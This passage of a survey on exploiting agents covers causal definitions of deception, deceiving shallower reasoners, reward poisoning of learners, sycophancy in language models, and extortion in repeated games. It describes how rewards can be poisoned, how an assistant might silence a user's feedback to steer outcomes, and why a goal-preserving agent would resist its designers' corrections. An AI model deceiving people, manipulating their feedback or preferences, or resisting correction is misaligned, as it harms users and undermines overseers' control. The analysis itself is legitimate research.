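A seller's payoffs determine whether it gains from the swap, and so whether a buyer can rely on its statistics. Lin and Liu's dealer gets 2 for any sale and 1 for keeping a good car, so the swap raises its average from 1.2 to 1.5. A buyer who understands this expects the swap and buys nothing. The seller in the contract example earns 5 whether a contract is good or bad, so it gains nothing by swapping one for the other. Lin and Liu prove that every reporting rule is credible in this sense when the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the facts it reports.

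A sender who cannot commit may still do well against a receiver who accounts for this. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) shows that a sender who chooses which results to disclose can sometimes achieve the full persuasion outcome, if disclosing nothing leads the receiver to take the action the sender likes least. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) identifies conditions under which limited commitment leaves the sender strictly worse off. In both papers, the receiver considers the sender's incentives, unlike the trusting buyer.

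### A definition of deception in causal games

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, turn a philosophical definition of deception into one that an observer can test from behaviour. To deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that the deceiver does not itself believe. They define the terms as follows:

- An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it knew the statement was true, and would have acted differently had it known the statement was false.
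- An agent intends to influence something if that influence was its reason for choosing its action.
- A signaller deceives a target about a statement if it intends to bring about the target's decision, the target believes the statement, the statement is false, and the signaller doesn't believe it.

In their main example, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. Only the signaller knows which. The signaller either defends or retreats, and the target sees this and decides whether to attack. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The signaller gets 2 if it is not attacked, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

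| Signaller's type and action | Payoff if attacked | Payoff if not attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, defends | 1 | 3 |
| Strong, retreats | 0 | 2 |
| Weak, defends | 0 | 2 |
| Weak, retreats | 1 | 3 |

In one Nash equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller gets 2 by defending and would get 1 by retreating, so it bluffs. The target can't tell a weak defender from a strong one, so it holds back, which gets it 0.9 on average, compared with 0.1 for attacking.

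When the signaller is weak, this meets every part of the definition. The target has a false belief, because it acts as though it knew the signaller was strong and would have attacked if it had known the signaller was weak. The signaller defends in order to prevent an attack, since a weak signaller would retreat and get 3 if the target never attacked anyone. The signaller doesn't count as believing that it is strong, because it would defend whether it was strong or weak.

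Yet the target's probabilities are correct. It knows that one defender in ten is weak, and "believes" that this one is strong only in the sense that it acts as if that were true. It gets 0.9 on average, which is less than the 1 it would get from an honest signaller but the same as it would get with no signal. The buyer who signs a bad contract under the persuasive rule also has a false belief in this sense, despite knowing that half of such contracts are bad. One has to compare payoffs to find out whether deception is also exploitation.

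*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a more precise test for intention. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for it, provided that the other action was also certain to cause that outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would not start the fire if he were going to receive the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still start it if the car were going to burn anyway, so the car's destruction is a side effect.

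By this test, an exploiter can deceive on purpose and harm the target only as a side effect. The seller who forges a reference intends the buyer to sign, because it would have no use for the forgery if the buyer were certain to sign without it. But the seller doesn't intend the buyer's loss, because it earns 5 however the contract turns out and would still forge the reference if the buyer were going to lose 4 anyway.

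The definition excludes honest mistakes. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli describe a tennis umpire who sees the ball correctly 99% of the time but calls a ball in when it was out. The player has a false belief, but the umpire shares it and so hasn't deceived anyone. Nor has the seller who passes on a forged reference in good faith. In another case, one submarine honestly signals the location of a minefield to another, but noise garbles the message. The signaller meant to influence the other submarine but not to mislead it.

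*A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) gives an earlier version that doesn't refer to beliefs or intentions. The test is whether the target would act differently if it could observe the hidden fact, and whether the signaller would then lose its incentive to influence the target. This covers lies of omission, and even cases where the signaller denies the target information that the signaller itself lacks. The paper proves that no agent has an incentive to deceive a target about something the target observes at every decision.

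The later definition is closer to what people usually mean by deception, but it requires more evidence. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour may not reveal what an agent believes or intends. They also note that a yes-or-no definition of belief is less precise than a continuous measure. In the example, the target would count as believing that the signaller was strong whether it put the chance at 0.9 or 0.51, because it would hold back in both cases.

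### Agents that model others to a limited depth

A buyer who trusts a dishonest seller could in principle have considered that the seller might cheat. Some agents can't consider such a possibility, however carefully they reason, because they can model other agents' reasoning only to a limited depth. In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) explain how an agent that reasons more deeply can exploit this limit, and they propose a defence.

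They measure the depth of an agent's reasoning about others in levels. An agent at level −1 reacts to what other agents do without modeling them. An agent at level 0 assumes that others are at level −1 and tries to infer what they want from their actions. An agent at level 1 assumes that others are at level 0, so it can predict what a level-0 agent will conclude from each of its actions and choose actions that lead to a useful conclusion.

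The level-0 agent can only consider opponents with no interest in what it believes, so it treats a misleading signal as innocent behaviour. It can't add the level-1 agent to its list of possible opponents, because the level-1 agent's reasoning contains a model of the level-0 agent. To simulate that opponent, it would have to simulate itself, which leads to a paradox of self-reference. Moving up a level solves the problem for one opponent but leaves the agent open to manipulation from the level above.

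Alon and colleagues test this in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as offered, and if it refuses, both get nothing. The level-0 receiver considers three types of sender. One makes random offers. The other two try to keep as much as possible, but differ in how much they must keep for a deal to be worthwhile (0.1 and 0.5).

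The receiver does well against the simple senders. A sender that wants to keep the money starts with an offer close to zero, so the receiver identifies it quickly and refuses until the offers improve. Refusing a random sender achieves nothing, so the receiver does best by accepting its every offer.

A level-1 sender takes advantage of this by pretending to be random. It opens with a fairly high offer, which reduces the sender's payoff only once. A greedy sender would be very unlikely to make such an offer, so the receiver concludes that it is facing a random sender. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, but the receiver still believes the sender is random, because a random sender is equally likely to make any offer, and keeps accepting. On average, the level-1 sender keeps 40% to 70% more than the receiver expects, depending on its threshold.

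The second game is zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Chance picks one of two payoff tables, and only the row player knows which. The numbers below are the row player's gains.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Neither player sees its payoffs until the end, so the column player must infer which payoff table is in use from the row player's moves. A simple row player picks the row with the higher average, which is the top row in table 1 and the bottom row in table 2. A level-0 column player works this out and chooses the column where it loses nothing. A level-1 row player therefore opens with the bottom row when the real table is 1. The column player concludes that the table is 2, picks the left column and loses 4. The average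 gap between the two players' rewards is 7 points.

A level-2 column player expects the bluff and picks the right column, which gains it 2 when the row player chooses the bottom row. The level-1 row player cannot explain this choice and attributes it to random error, so the column player is now exploiting the row player that had been trying to manipulate it.

Alon and colleagues define deception by four conditions. The deceiver does at least as well by deceiving as by any other policy, the target gives more weight to a false account of the deceiver than to the true one, the target does worse as a result, and the deceiver reasons at a deeper level than the target. This definition is narrower than Ward and colleagues' because it requires a loss, which brings it closer to exploitation through belief. But the depth condition would exclude a seller who forges a reference that an equally sophisticated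 buyer doesn't check.

### Detecting an opponent that the target can't model

Under the proposed defence, the target only has to notice that none of its explanations fits what it observes, and then respond in a way that makes deception unprofitable. It doesn't have to understand the deception. The name ℵ-IPOMDP combines the Hebrew letter aleph with the abbreviation for an existing framework, the interactive partially observable Markov decision process, in which agents plan while uncertain about one another.

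The detector makes two checks in each round, for every type of opponent that the target considers:

1. It simulates 200 sequences of moves that this type might have made and measures how much a standard file-compression program can shrink each one. If the real sequence shrinks by an unusual amount, it is not typical of this type.
2. It simulates the total reward that the target would have earned against this type. If the real total falls outside the expected range, this type is again a poor match.

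A compression test can reveal a pattern that ordinary Bayesian updating misses. A random sender is exactly as likely to offer 0.1 twelve times in a row as to make any other particular sequence of offers, so the repetition doesn't count against the random hypothesis. But most random sequences are hard to compress, and twelve identical offers are easy to compress. The reward check is more direct, because a random sender would give the receiver about 6 units over 12 rounds, while constant offers of 0.1 would give it 1.2.

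If an opponent fails either check for a given type, the target rules out that type for the rest of the game. Once no types remain, the target abandons its usual policy. In the ultimatum game it refuses every further offer, so both players get nothing. In the zero-sum game it plays the move with the best worst case. A level-1 sender can simulate the receiver, including its detector, so it knows what will happen if it is caught.

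In the ultimatum game, the threat changes the sender's behaviour before it is carried out. The sender still pretends to be random, but it has to vary its offers and pay the receiver enough to stay within the expected range. At one setting, the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. In the zero-sum game, the level-1 row player notices that the level-2 column player's moves are atypical and switches to the safe row. The column player's best reply is then the column that gives both players 0.

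The results depend heavily on how strict the detector is. Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of settings in the ultimatum game. (The paper gives the number of runs per combination as 50 in one place and 20 in another.) The outcomes for the receiver varied with the sender:

- Against a deceptive sender with the low threshold, the best combination doubled the receiver's reward from the 0.1 per round that it gets without the detector. Some other combinations more than halved it.
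- Against a deceptive sender with the high threshold, the receiver beat 0.1 only at the most lenient setting. This sender gains nothing from offers of a half or more, so it can't afford to imitate a random sender for long. It soon triggers the punishment, which leaves both players with little.
- Against a genuinely random sender, the detector did harm. Even lenient settings cut the receiver's average from about 0.5 to 0.4, and at strict settings the chance of a false alarm rose almost to 1.

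No single setting was best against all three senders, so a target that doesn't know which sender it faces can't choose the best setting in advance. The simulations also favour the target because it knows every type of sender except the deceptive one. A real agent's list of honest types would be less accurate, so it would probably raise more false alarms. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that the detector can't distinguish deception from an ordinary error in the target's model, and may even react to an unexpectedly generous opponent.

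A sender could escape detection by perfectly imitating a random sender, but it would then have to give away half the money and would gain nothing from the deception. The detector therefore limits how much a deceiver can take, even if it never exposes one. The threat of detection works only if the exploiter knows about it and has future rewards to lose, so it would not deter a seller who makes one sale and disappears.

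### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

The receiver in the ultimatum game considers three hypotheses about the sender, and all three are false. Statisticians call the model of such an agent misspecified. Bayes' rule only shifts probability among the hypotheses an agent already has, so further evidence can make any agent with a misspecified model more confident in a false hypothesis.

Suppose the buyer deals with the same seller repeatedly and learns after each signing whether the contract was good. It assumes that the seller is either careful, in which case 80% of its contracts are good, or careless, in which case 60% are. In fact, only 30% are good. Each outcome multiplies the odds in favour of "careless" by about 1.5 on average, so after 20 contracts the odds have shifted by a factor of nearly 3,000. The buyer is now almost certain that 60% of contracts are good. It therefore values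 signing at 20 × 0.6 − 10 = +2 and keeps signing, though it loses an average of 4 each time.

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, state this formally, using a theory by the economists Esponda and Pouzo. They measure the distance between the true process Q and a hypothesis Q_θ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(Q ‖ Q_θ) = Σ Q(y) × ln(Q(y) / Q_θ(y))

The sum is over every possible outcome y, and the divergence is 0 only if the hypothesis assigns the right probability to each. A model is misspecified if, for some action, even the closest hypothesis has a divergence above 0. As evidence accumulates, the agent's beliefs settle on the closest hypothesis. In the example, the divergence is about 0.18 for the careless seller and 0.58 for the careful one, so the buyer settles on "careless".

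The buyer could have discovered the problem by testing its best hypothesis instead of only comparing it with the other one. If 60% of contracts were good, the chance of finding 6 or fewer good ones in 20 would be less than 1 in 100. The aleph detector relies on the same kind of test. The buyer can learn from it that something is wrong, but not that the true figure is 30%.

An agent's actions also affect which evidence it sees. Esponda and Pouzo call an action a Berk–Nash equilibrium if it is the best choice under the beliefs that best fit the evidence it generates. Signing is such an equilibrium for the misspecified buyer, because it produces outcomes that favour the 60% hypothesis, and signing is the best choice under that hypothesis. Some agents instead cycle through actions, each of which produces evidence that justifies the next. Esponda and Pouzo's broader concept of Berk–Nash rationalizability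 covers these cases too.

A false belief can also survive without any misspecification if it stops the agent from gathering evidence against it. Suppose a rival persuades the buyer that a reliable supplier's contracts are mostly bad. The buyer declines them all, so it never learns how they would have turned out and has no reason to change its mind, even if it considered the truth possible from the beginning.

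Xu and colleagues apply the theory to language models. One of their examples is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. If a model can't distinguish approval from accuracy, each approving response to a sycophantic answer appears to confirm that agreeing was correct. They report that experiments on six model families produced the patterns they had predicted, with safe behaviour confined to narrow ranges of rewards. These results are evidence that the theory can describe such behaviour, but not that the models have the false beliefs it attributes to them, since several combinations of beliefs and preferences can lead to the same choices. The paper studies errors that arise in training, with no exploiter involved.

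Its main recommendation is to change which beliefs an agent can hold, not only the rewards it receives. The buyer can do this easily by adding a third hypothesis, that 30% of contracts are good. The evidence soon favours that hypothesis, and the buyer stops signing. It is harder to defend against an exploiter who chooses its strategy after learning which hypotheses the target considers. The level-1 sender did this when it imitated a random sender, the one type whose offers the receiver would never refuse.

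## Theory: altering what the target wants

A buyer who knows that a contract is bad will still sign it if signing brings something else the buyer wants. The seller can arrange this by adding a bribe to what the buyer receives or by changing what the buyer wants. Sometimes the seller needs to do neither, because the buyer's existing preferences contradict one another and the seller can profit from that.

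A bribe usually doesn't exploit the person who takes it, because the payment outweighs the loss by their existing preferences. If the buyer is acting for an employer, though, the employer still loses the 4. A threat also works through the target's existing preferences. Giving the buyer a new taste can secure the same signature as a bribe, but the seller pays the buyer nothing and the buyer bears the whole loss.

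Bribing an agent is harder to distinguish from changing its preferences when the agent is software that learns from rewards. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), agents learn to reward one another, which can lead to cooperation. The paper leaves open how to prevent an agent from using these rewards to exploit the others. Such a reward is a bribe if the recipient's only goal is reward, but if a designer uses reward to measure how well the recipient does a job, rewards from other agents can draw it away from that job.

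### Poisoning a learner's rewards

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by giving it a number, called a reward, after each action, and the agent looks for the policy that earns the most. In reward poisoning, an attacker changes these numbers so that the agent learns a policy of the attacker's choice. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, write the attacker's task as an optimisation problem:

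minimise ‖R̂ − R‖ subject to ρ̂(π†) ≥ ρ̂(π) + ε for every other deterministic policy π

R is the true reward function, R̂ is the poisoned one, and π† is the policy the attacker wants. ρ̂(π) is the score of policy π under the poisoned rewards. The attacker looks for the smallest change to R that makes π† the best policy by a margin of ε.

In the contract example, signing is worth −4 and declining is worth 0, so any bonus above 4 for signing is enough. The implanted taste, worth 6, was larger than necessary. A seller who can alter both rewards can make a smaller change overall, because the formula measures the change as a straight-line distance. Raising the reward for signing by 2 and lowering the reward for declining by 2 closes the gap with a distance of about 2.8 instead of 4. The size of the change needed also depends on how bad the attacker's policy was to begin with, as *Policy Teaching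 via Environment Poisoning* (2020) shows with a lower bound.

The agent's loss is measurable because the true rewards still exist, even though the agent can't see them. Banihashem and colleagues give an example with four states in which the best policy scores 0.34. The poisoned agent scores 0.11 by the poisoned rewards but −0.42 by the true ones. (A caption in the paper gives these two figures the other way round, but its comparison with the defended agent only makes sense in this order.)

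Their defence relies on the attacker making the smallest possible change to the rewards, which leaves some alternatives scoring exactly ε less than the attacker's chosen policy. An agent that knows this can work out which true rewards could have led to the poisoned ones, and pick the policy that does best in the worst case among them.

Suppose ε is 0.1. The buyer sees a reward of −1.95 for signing and −2.05 for declining. These may be the true values, or signing may really be worse and declining better, each by the same unknown amount, so always signing could be disastrous. The policy with the best worst case is to sign half the time, because the attacker's changes to the two rewards then cancel out. The buyer now loses an average of 2 instead of 4. In the four-state example, the defence raises the agent's true score from −0.42 to 0.03. But a seller who implants the full taste of 6 escapes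 this defence, because signing then leads by 2 and doesn't look like a near-tie.

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who intervenes while the agent is still learning. Suppose the seller leaves the reward for signing at −4 but makes declining appear worth −5. The seller has to falsify a reward only when the buyer declines, which a competent learner will soon rarely do. The average amount of falsification per contract therefore shrinks towards zero, even though the buyer loses 4 on nearly every contract.

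Some learners are naturally resistant to this. Suppose a buyer must sign either one or two contracts a day and assumes that its loss is proportional to the number it signs. The seller wants it to sign two. If the seller leaves the reward for two at −8, the buyer infers that the reward for one would be −4 and keeps preferring one. To keep the buyer signing two, the seller would have to falsify the reward for two every day, and the total amount of falsification would grow in proportion to the number of days.

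Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues proved that solving a single optimisation problem distinguishes vulnerable cases from resistant ones when rewards and transitions are linear in the features the learner uses. They also approximated more complex environments in this form and found that those the theory marks as vulnerable were markedly easier to poison than those it marks as robust. The proof applies to the approximation and may not hold for the original environment.

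Reward poisoning changes an agent's preferences if the rewards define its aims. If the agent instead treats rewards as evidence of what its owner wants, poisoning gives it a false belief about its owner.

### Changing what an assistant learns about its user

An assistant that learns its goals from a person's feedback is vulnerable to interference with that feedback. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* describes a game in which two people each have an AI assistant that can make two types of vaccine. The two people want different proportions of each type. Each assistant shares its user's goal but doesn't know what it is, so it has to learn from what the user says. All four players can see what the others do.

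One assistant can stop the other user from giving any feedback. Suppose this user wants only type 2, but their assistant makes equal amounts of both types when it gets no feedback. Blocking the feedback then leads to more of type 1, which suits the manipulator. The user's preferences haven't changed, and their assistant is still trying to satisfy them, but it no longer knows what they are.

In the post, Francis Rhys Ward proposes a remedy called the shared value prior, in which designers build assistants to assume that all people want similar things. The manipulator can then learn about its own user from what the other user says. For example, if silencing the other user is worth 3 to the manipulator and hearing them is worth 5, it does better to listen.

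Rohin Shah objected in the comments that this could only be temporary. As the assistant learns, the value of hearing more falls, and once it drops below 3, the assistant has a reason to silence the user again. Ward agreed that this was a problem and suggested keeping assistants uncertain for longer, for example by modelling preferences as changing over time. Another commenter pointed out that an assistant with many users could learn enough from some of them and manipulate the rest. The assumption may also be false, and even if true, it could lead an assistant to interrogate people for information. The remedy therefore weakens the incentive to manipulate in some circumstances but doesn't remove it.

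People can distort feedback without help from an AI system. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) considers several people who teach one robot by demonstration. Each person's best demonstration depends on what the others show the robot, because what it learns affects them all. Someone who wants a mild change may therefore demonstrate an extreme one. Letting one person choose for everybody removes this problem but leaves the others with no say.

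### Money pumps and coherent preferences

Suppose someone will pay $1 to swap an apple for an orange, and then $1 to swap the orange back for an apple. A trader who makes both swaps leaves them with an apple, as before, and $2 less. This is called a money pump, and it works without lying to the target or changing them.

Many writers have used money pumps to predict how advanced AI will behave. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines an argument inspired by Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on AI risk. It concerns AI systems at least roughly as capable as humans, and starts from four conditions on preferences:

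- **Completeness:** given any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other such gamble is worse.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B, whatever the rest of the gamble contains.

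A mathematical theorem shows that an agent who meets all four conditions acts as if it were maximising expected utility. The argument's other premises are that anyone who violates a condition is open to a money pump, and that capable AI systems will not be open to one. Its conclusion is that such systems will act as expected-utility maximisers, which is supposed to help us predict what they will do.

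Bales rejects each step. He notes that nobody has found a money pump that exploits agents who violate continuity. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of disaster, and the same amount to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. This may be unwise, but the agent gets a real reduction in risk, so it isn't a sure loss. One can repair the argument with a theory of choice that doesn't need continuity, though this may let us conclude less about behaviour, or by treating continuity as a simplifying assumption.

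Bales's second objection is that full protection from money pumps may not be worthwhile. A money pump does harm only if somebody knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to trade. Checking every preference for consistency takes computation that the agent could use for something else. Company boards survive in competitive markets even though majority voting can leave them with circular preferences. On a board of three, one pair of directors may prefer X to Y, another pair Y to Z, and the remaining pair Z to X. Bales accepts a weaker claim, that pressure to be competent will push AI systems closer to consistency, especially in the situations where others are most likely to exploit them.

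A perfectly consistent agent can still lose to lies, threats or a better-informed trader. The buyer with the forged reference meets all four conditions but loses 4. Being immune to money pumps therefore protects an agent from only a small part of what an exploiter can do.

The last objection is that any behaviour can count as maximising expected utility. The person who paid to swap fruit twice may have wanted an orange at noon and an apple at one o'clock, in which case both swaps gave them what they wanted. The theory is therefore informative only with separate evidence of what the agent wants. Bales suggests drawing this evidence from current training methods or from general reasons to expect simple goals, but either approach requires the knowledge of future systems that the argument was meant to supply.

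Consistent preferences can also produce a money pump if they change between trades. Bales describes successive governments that prefer X to Y, then Y to Z, then Z to X. A trader who could alter tastes at will might make a customer with an apple love oranges, charge them to swap it for an orange, then make them love apples and charge them to swap back. Each swap is a gain by the customer's preferences at the time. But the customer ends up with the same apple and $2 less, which is a loss by both their first and last preferences. The loss is harder to judge when the new taste lasts and the customer ends up with something different.

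### Which preferences should measure the loss?

The implanted taste leaves the buyer 4 worse off by its old preferences and 2 better off by its new ones. Two other cases can have exactly the same numbers:

- A piano teacher talks someone into a course of lessons. By the pupil's tastes at the start, the lessons are dull and expensive, for a net loss of 4. Practice gives the pupil a love of music worth 6.
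- A neighbour who keeps hens gives someone a truthful account of how factory farms treat them. The listener comes to care about hens and buys the neighbour's dearer eggs. This is a loss of 4 by the listener's old preferences and a gain of 2 by the new ones.

If the teacher and the neighbour each gain 5, as the seller does, few people would say that either had exploited anyone. But any standard based only on payoffs before and after would treat all three cases alike, so it must get at least one of them wrong.

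Learning facts is easier to deal with. If the neighbour had shown that the cheap eggs carried a disease, the listener would have bought different eggs without changing what they ultimately wanted. Their old preferences, combined with the true probabilities, would already have favoured the safer eggs.

**Judging by the old preferences** correctly counts the implanted taste as a loss, and an exploiter can't change that verdict afterwards. But it also counts the piano lessons and the eggs as losses. It treats whatever a person wanted first as final, which is hard to defend for a child or for anyone who has outgrown a prejudice.

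**Judging by the new preferences** gives the right answer for the lessons and the eggs, but it lets the exploiter influence how its own act is judged. Instilling a taste worth 60 would turn the loss of 4 into a gain of 56. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formally models the problem with a family of reward functions, R_θ, where θ is the person's preferences at the time, so the same event can have several values. The paper shows that existing AI alignment methods may systematically encourage questionable influence on people in this setting.

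For example, suppose an assistant tries to maximise the buyer's satisfaction, as measured by the buyer's preferences at each moment. The buyer will be offered 50 bad contracts. An honest assistant helps the buyer decline them all and scores 0. An assistant that first implants the taste for deals scores 50 × 2 = 100, while the buyer loses 200 by its original preferences.

Economists faced the same choice between old and new tastes when they studied advertising that changes tastes. Dixit and Norman (1978), in *Advertising and Welfare*, found that a market produces too much such advertising, even judged by the tastes people have after seeing it. Part of the intuition is that an advertisement can raise the price, so existing customers pay more for the same product. If this result held generally, one could condemn some manipulation without making that choice. But Shapiro (1980), in a comment on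 the paper, showed that the analysis fails when there is more than one consumer. It assumes that before the advertising, the goods already went to the people who would value them most by the later tastes. If they didn't, the advertising can bring a gain by moving goods to those people, which Dixit and Norman leave out.

**Judging by what the target would endorse on reflection** seems to offer a solution. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) objects that relying on a person's momentary preferences favours their earlier states, since people come to regret some things they wanted and to be glad of others they disliked. It proposes judging a course of events by how far the person still supports it, given the preferences they hold at the end. The pupil's lessons and telling the listener about the hens both pass this test, because the pupil and the listener are glad of them afterwards.

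But the buyer with the implanted taste may be glad too, because if the taste lasts, the buyer's final preferences are the ones the seller implanted. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that the verdict also depends on when one asks. If the taste wears off after a year, the buyer approves of the contract at six months and regrets it at eighteen.

How the preferences changed therefore matters, as well as what they changed to. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a paper on people whose moral judgements shift over time, distinguishes legitimate changes, which an AI system should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it may ignore. There is a stronger case for following a change that comes from thinking through the available information. Applying this test requires knowing what caused the change, and according to the paper, researchers still need methods for finding that out.

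One can combine the two ideas by asking whether the target would stand by its new preferences after learning exactly how it got them. The buyer probably wouldn't if it knew the seller had cultivated the taste to sell bad contracts. A stricter test is whether the target would have agreed to the change in advance.

| Standard | Implanted taste for deals | Piano lessons | Caring about hens |
|---|---|---|---|
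| Preferences before the change | Loss of 4 | Loss of 4 | Loss of 4 |
| Preferences after the change | Gain of 2 | Gain of 2 | Gain of 2 |
| Would the target stand by the change, knowing its cause? | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Would the target have agreed in advance, knowing the same? | No | Probably | Perhaps not |

Neither version is secure against a thorough exploiter. A seller that can implant a taste for deals might also make the buyer glad to have been persuaded, so the buyer would approve of its own manipulation. Asking for consent in advance avoids this but rules out some honest persuasion, because a person who doesn't yet care about hens may see no reason to start.

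The old preferences are still the best default for measuring a loss, because the exploiter didn't choose them and an observer can often record them in advance. The exception should be a change that the target would accept if it fully understood the cause, judging by standards the exploiter hasn't altered. This exception covers the teacher and the neighbour but not the seller.

### Why an agent would resist a change of goals

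An agent deciding whether to let its own goals change also has to choose a standard for judging the change. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three types of agent that can rewrite themselves. Suppose the buyer is about to see 50 bad contracts, and someone offers it a pill that would give it the taste for deals.

| Type of agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | What it expects to do after the pill | Value it puts on the pill |
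|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The new one | Sign all 50 | +100 |
| Ignorant | The current one | Decline all 50, as before | 0 |
| Realistic | The current one | Sign all 50 | −200 |

The hedonistic agent takes the pill, and would prefer one that made every outcome seem perfect. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess program of this type that finds a bug that lets it set its own utility to the maximum, after which it has no reason to play well. The ignorant agent is indifferent and may take the pill by accident. The realistic agent refuses because it foresees that it would later sign contracts it now considers bad.

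Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will make only harmless changes to itself. Any policy it switches to will choose actions that are as good, by its original utility function, as those of the policy it started with. This formalizes Omohundro's earlier argument that intelligent systems will tend to preserve their goals, since a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future self still pursues it.

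The proof assumes that the agent plans perfectly and knows which of its actions would modify it, and how. It also assumes that the agent's utility function and its beliefs about the world don't depend on whether it has modified itself. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, argue that the result fails for agents with limited rationality, which include all real agents.

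More importantly for exploitation, the theorem covers only changes that the agent makes to itself, so it doesn't apply to a seller who cultivates a taste in the buyer over several weeks. The same reasoning gives the buyer a motive to avoid that seller, but only if the buyer can see what the seller is doing. The theorem also doesn't rule out tampering with the signals that feed into the utility function. If an agent's goal is to earn reward, an attacker who falsifies the rewards can redirect its behaviour without changing the goal.

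An agent that did resist every change would cause problems of its own. It would refuse the piano lessons, because they are a loss by its current tastes. It would also resist its designers if they tried to correct a mistake in its goals. And it would have a reason to stop learning what people value if doing so would alter its utility function.

Designers can avoid the last problem by giving an assistant the fixed goal of serving its user and letting it learn what the user wants, as in the vaccine game. But the fixed goal does not protect the assistant from an exploiter who corrupts the feedback it learns from.

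## Theory: altering or steering how the target decides

The seller who persuades the buyer to accept whatever its peers accept replaces the buyer's decision procedure. An exploiter can often get the same result by leaving the procedure alone and controlling what it responds to. A learner changes its policy when its circumstances change, so anyone who controls those circumstances can steer the policy without changing how the learner learns.

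### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns more points in any single round, but players who meet repeatedly can reward and punish one another.

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can fix the relationship between the two scores, whatever the other does. In their example, the extortioner's average gain above 1 (the score for mutual defection) is always three times the target's. The extortioner only has to remember the previous round:

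| Previous round | Extortioner's chance of cooperating next | Change from its last move | Extortioner's gain above 1, minus three times the target's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Only the target cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = +7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The third column is the extortioner's chance of cooperating next minus its last move, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever. The last column is 26 times the third, so it must average zero too, and the extortioner therefore gains three times as much as the target. This holds for any strategy the target uses, so a longer memory doesn't help the target avoid this ratio. Press and Dyson derive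 the same result differently, using determinants.

The target can therefore raise its own score only by raising the extortioner's three times as much. It does best by always cooperating. Let x be the share of rounds in which the extortioner then cooperates. It cooperates with probability 11/13 after cooperating and 7/26 after defecting, so

x = (11/13)x + (7/26)(1 − x)

which gives x = 7/11. The target gets 3 in those rounds and 0 in the rest, an average of 21/11, or about 1.91. The extortioner gets 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73. If both had always cooperated, each would have got 3.

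Press and Dyson also simulated a target that repeatedly made small changes to improve its own score. With an extortion factor of 5, every run ended with the extortioner scoring its maximum of 3.94 and the target scoring 1.59. They did not prove that this always happens. A greedier extortioner can approach 13/3 (about 4.33), but the target's score then falls towards 1, which leaves it little reason to cooperate.

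A related strategy fixes the target's average score. A player who cooperates with probabilities 3/4, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 after the four outcomes in the table holds the target's average at exactly 2. The player could reward any pattern in the target's last 1,000 moves by switching slowly between such strategies. A target that learns from its score would then learn to produce that pattern.

The target keeps the same procedure of improving its own score, and the extortioner takes advantage of that. Whether this counts as exploitation depends on whether the extortioner would back down. If the extortioner has fixed its strategy and, as Press and Dyson put it, "gone to lunch", then always cooperating is the best reply and even a flawless target would do it, which is closer to coercion. If the extortioner is watching and would settle for less, the target's procedure is flawed, because it never considers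 that refusing might change the extortioner's strategy.

A target that does consider this is in an ultimatum game, where it can accept an unfair split or refuse it and leave both players worse off. If it refuses by always defecting, both players soon get 1 per round, so the target loses 0.91 per round and the extortioner loses 2.73. An extortioner who notices this has a good reason to offer better terms. A later paper, *Outlearning extortioners*, argues that players who refuse to give in can encourage fairness and cooperation.

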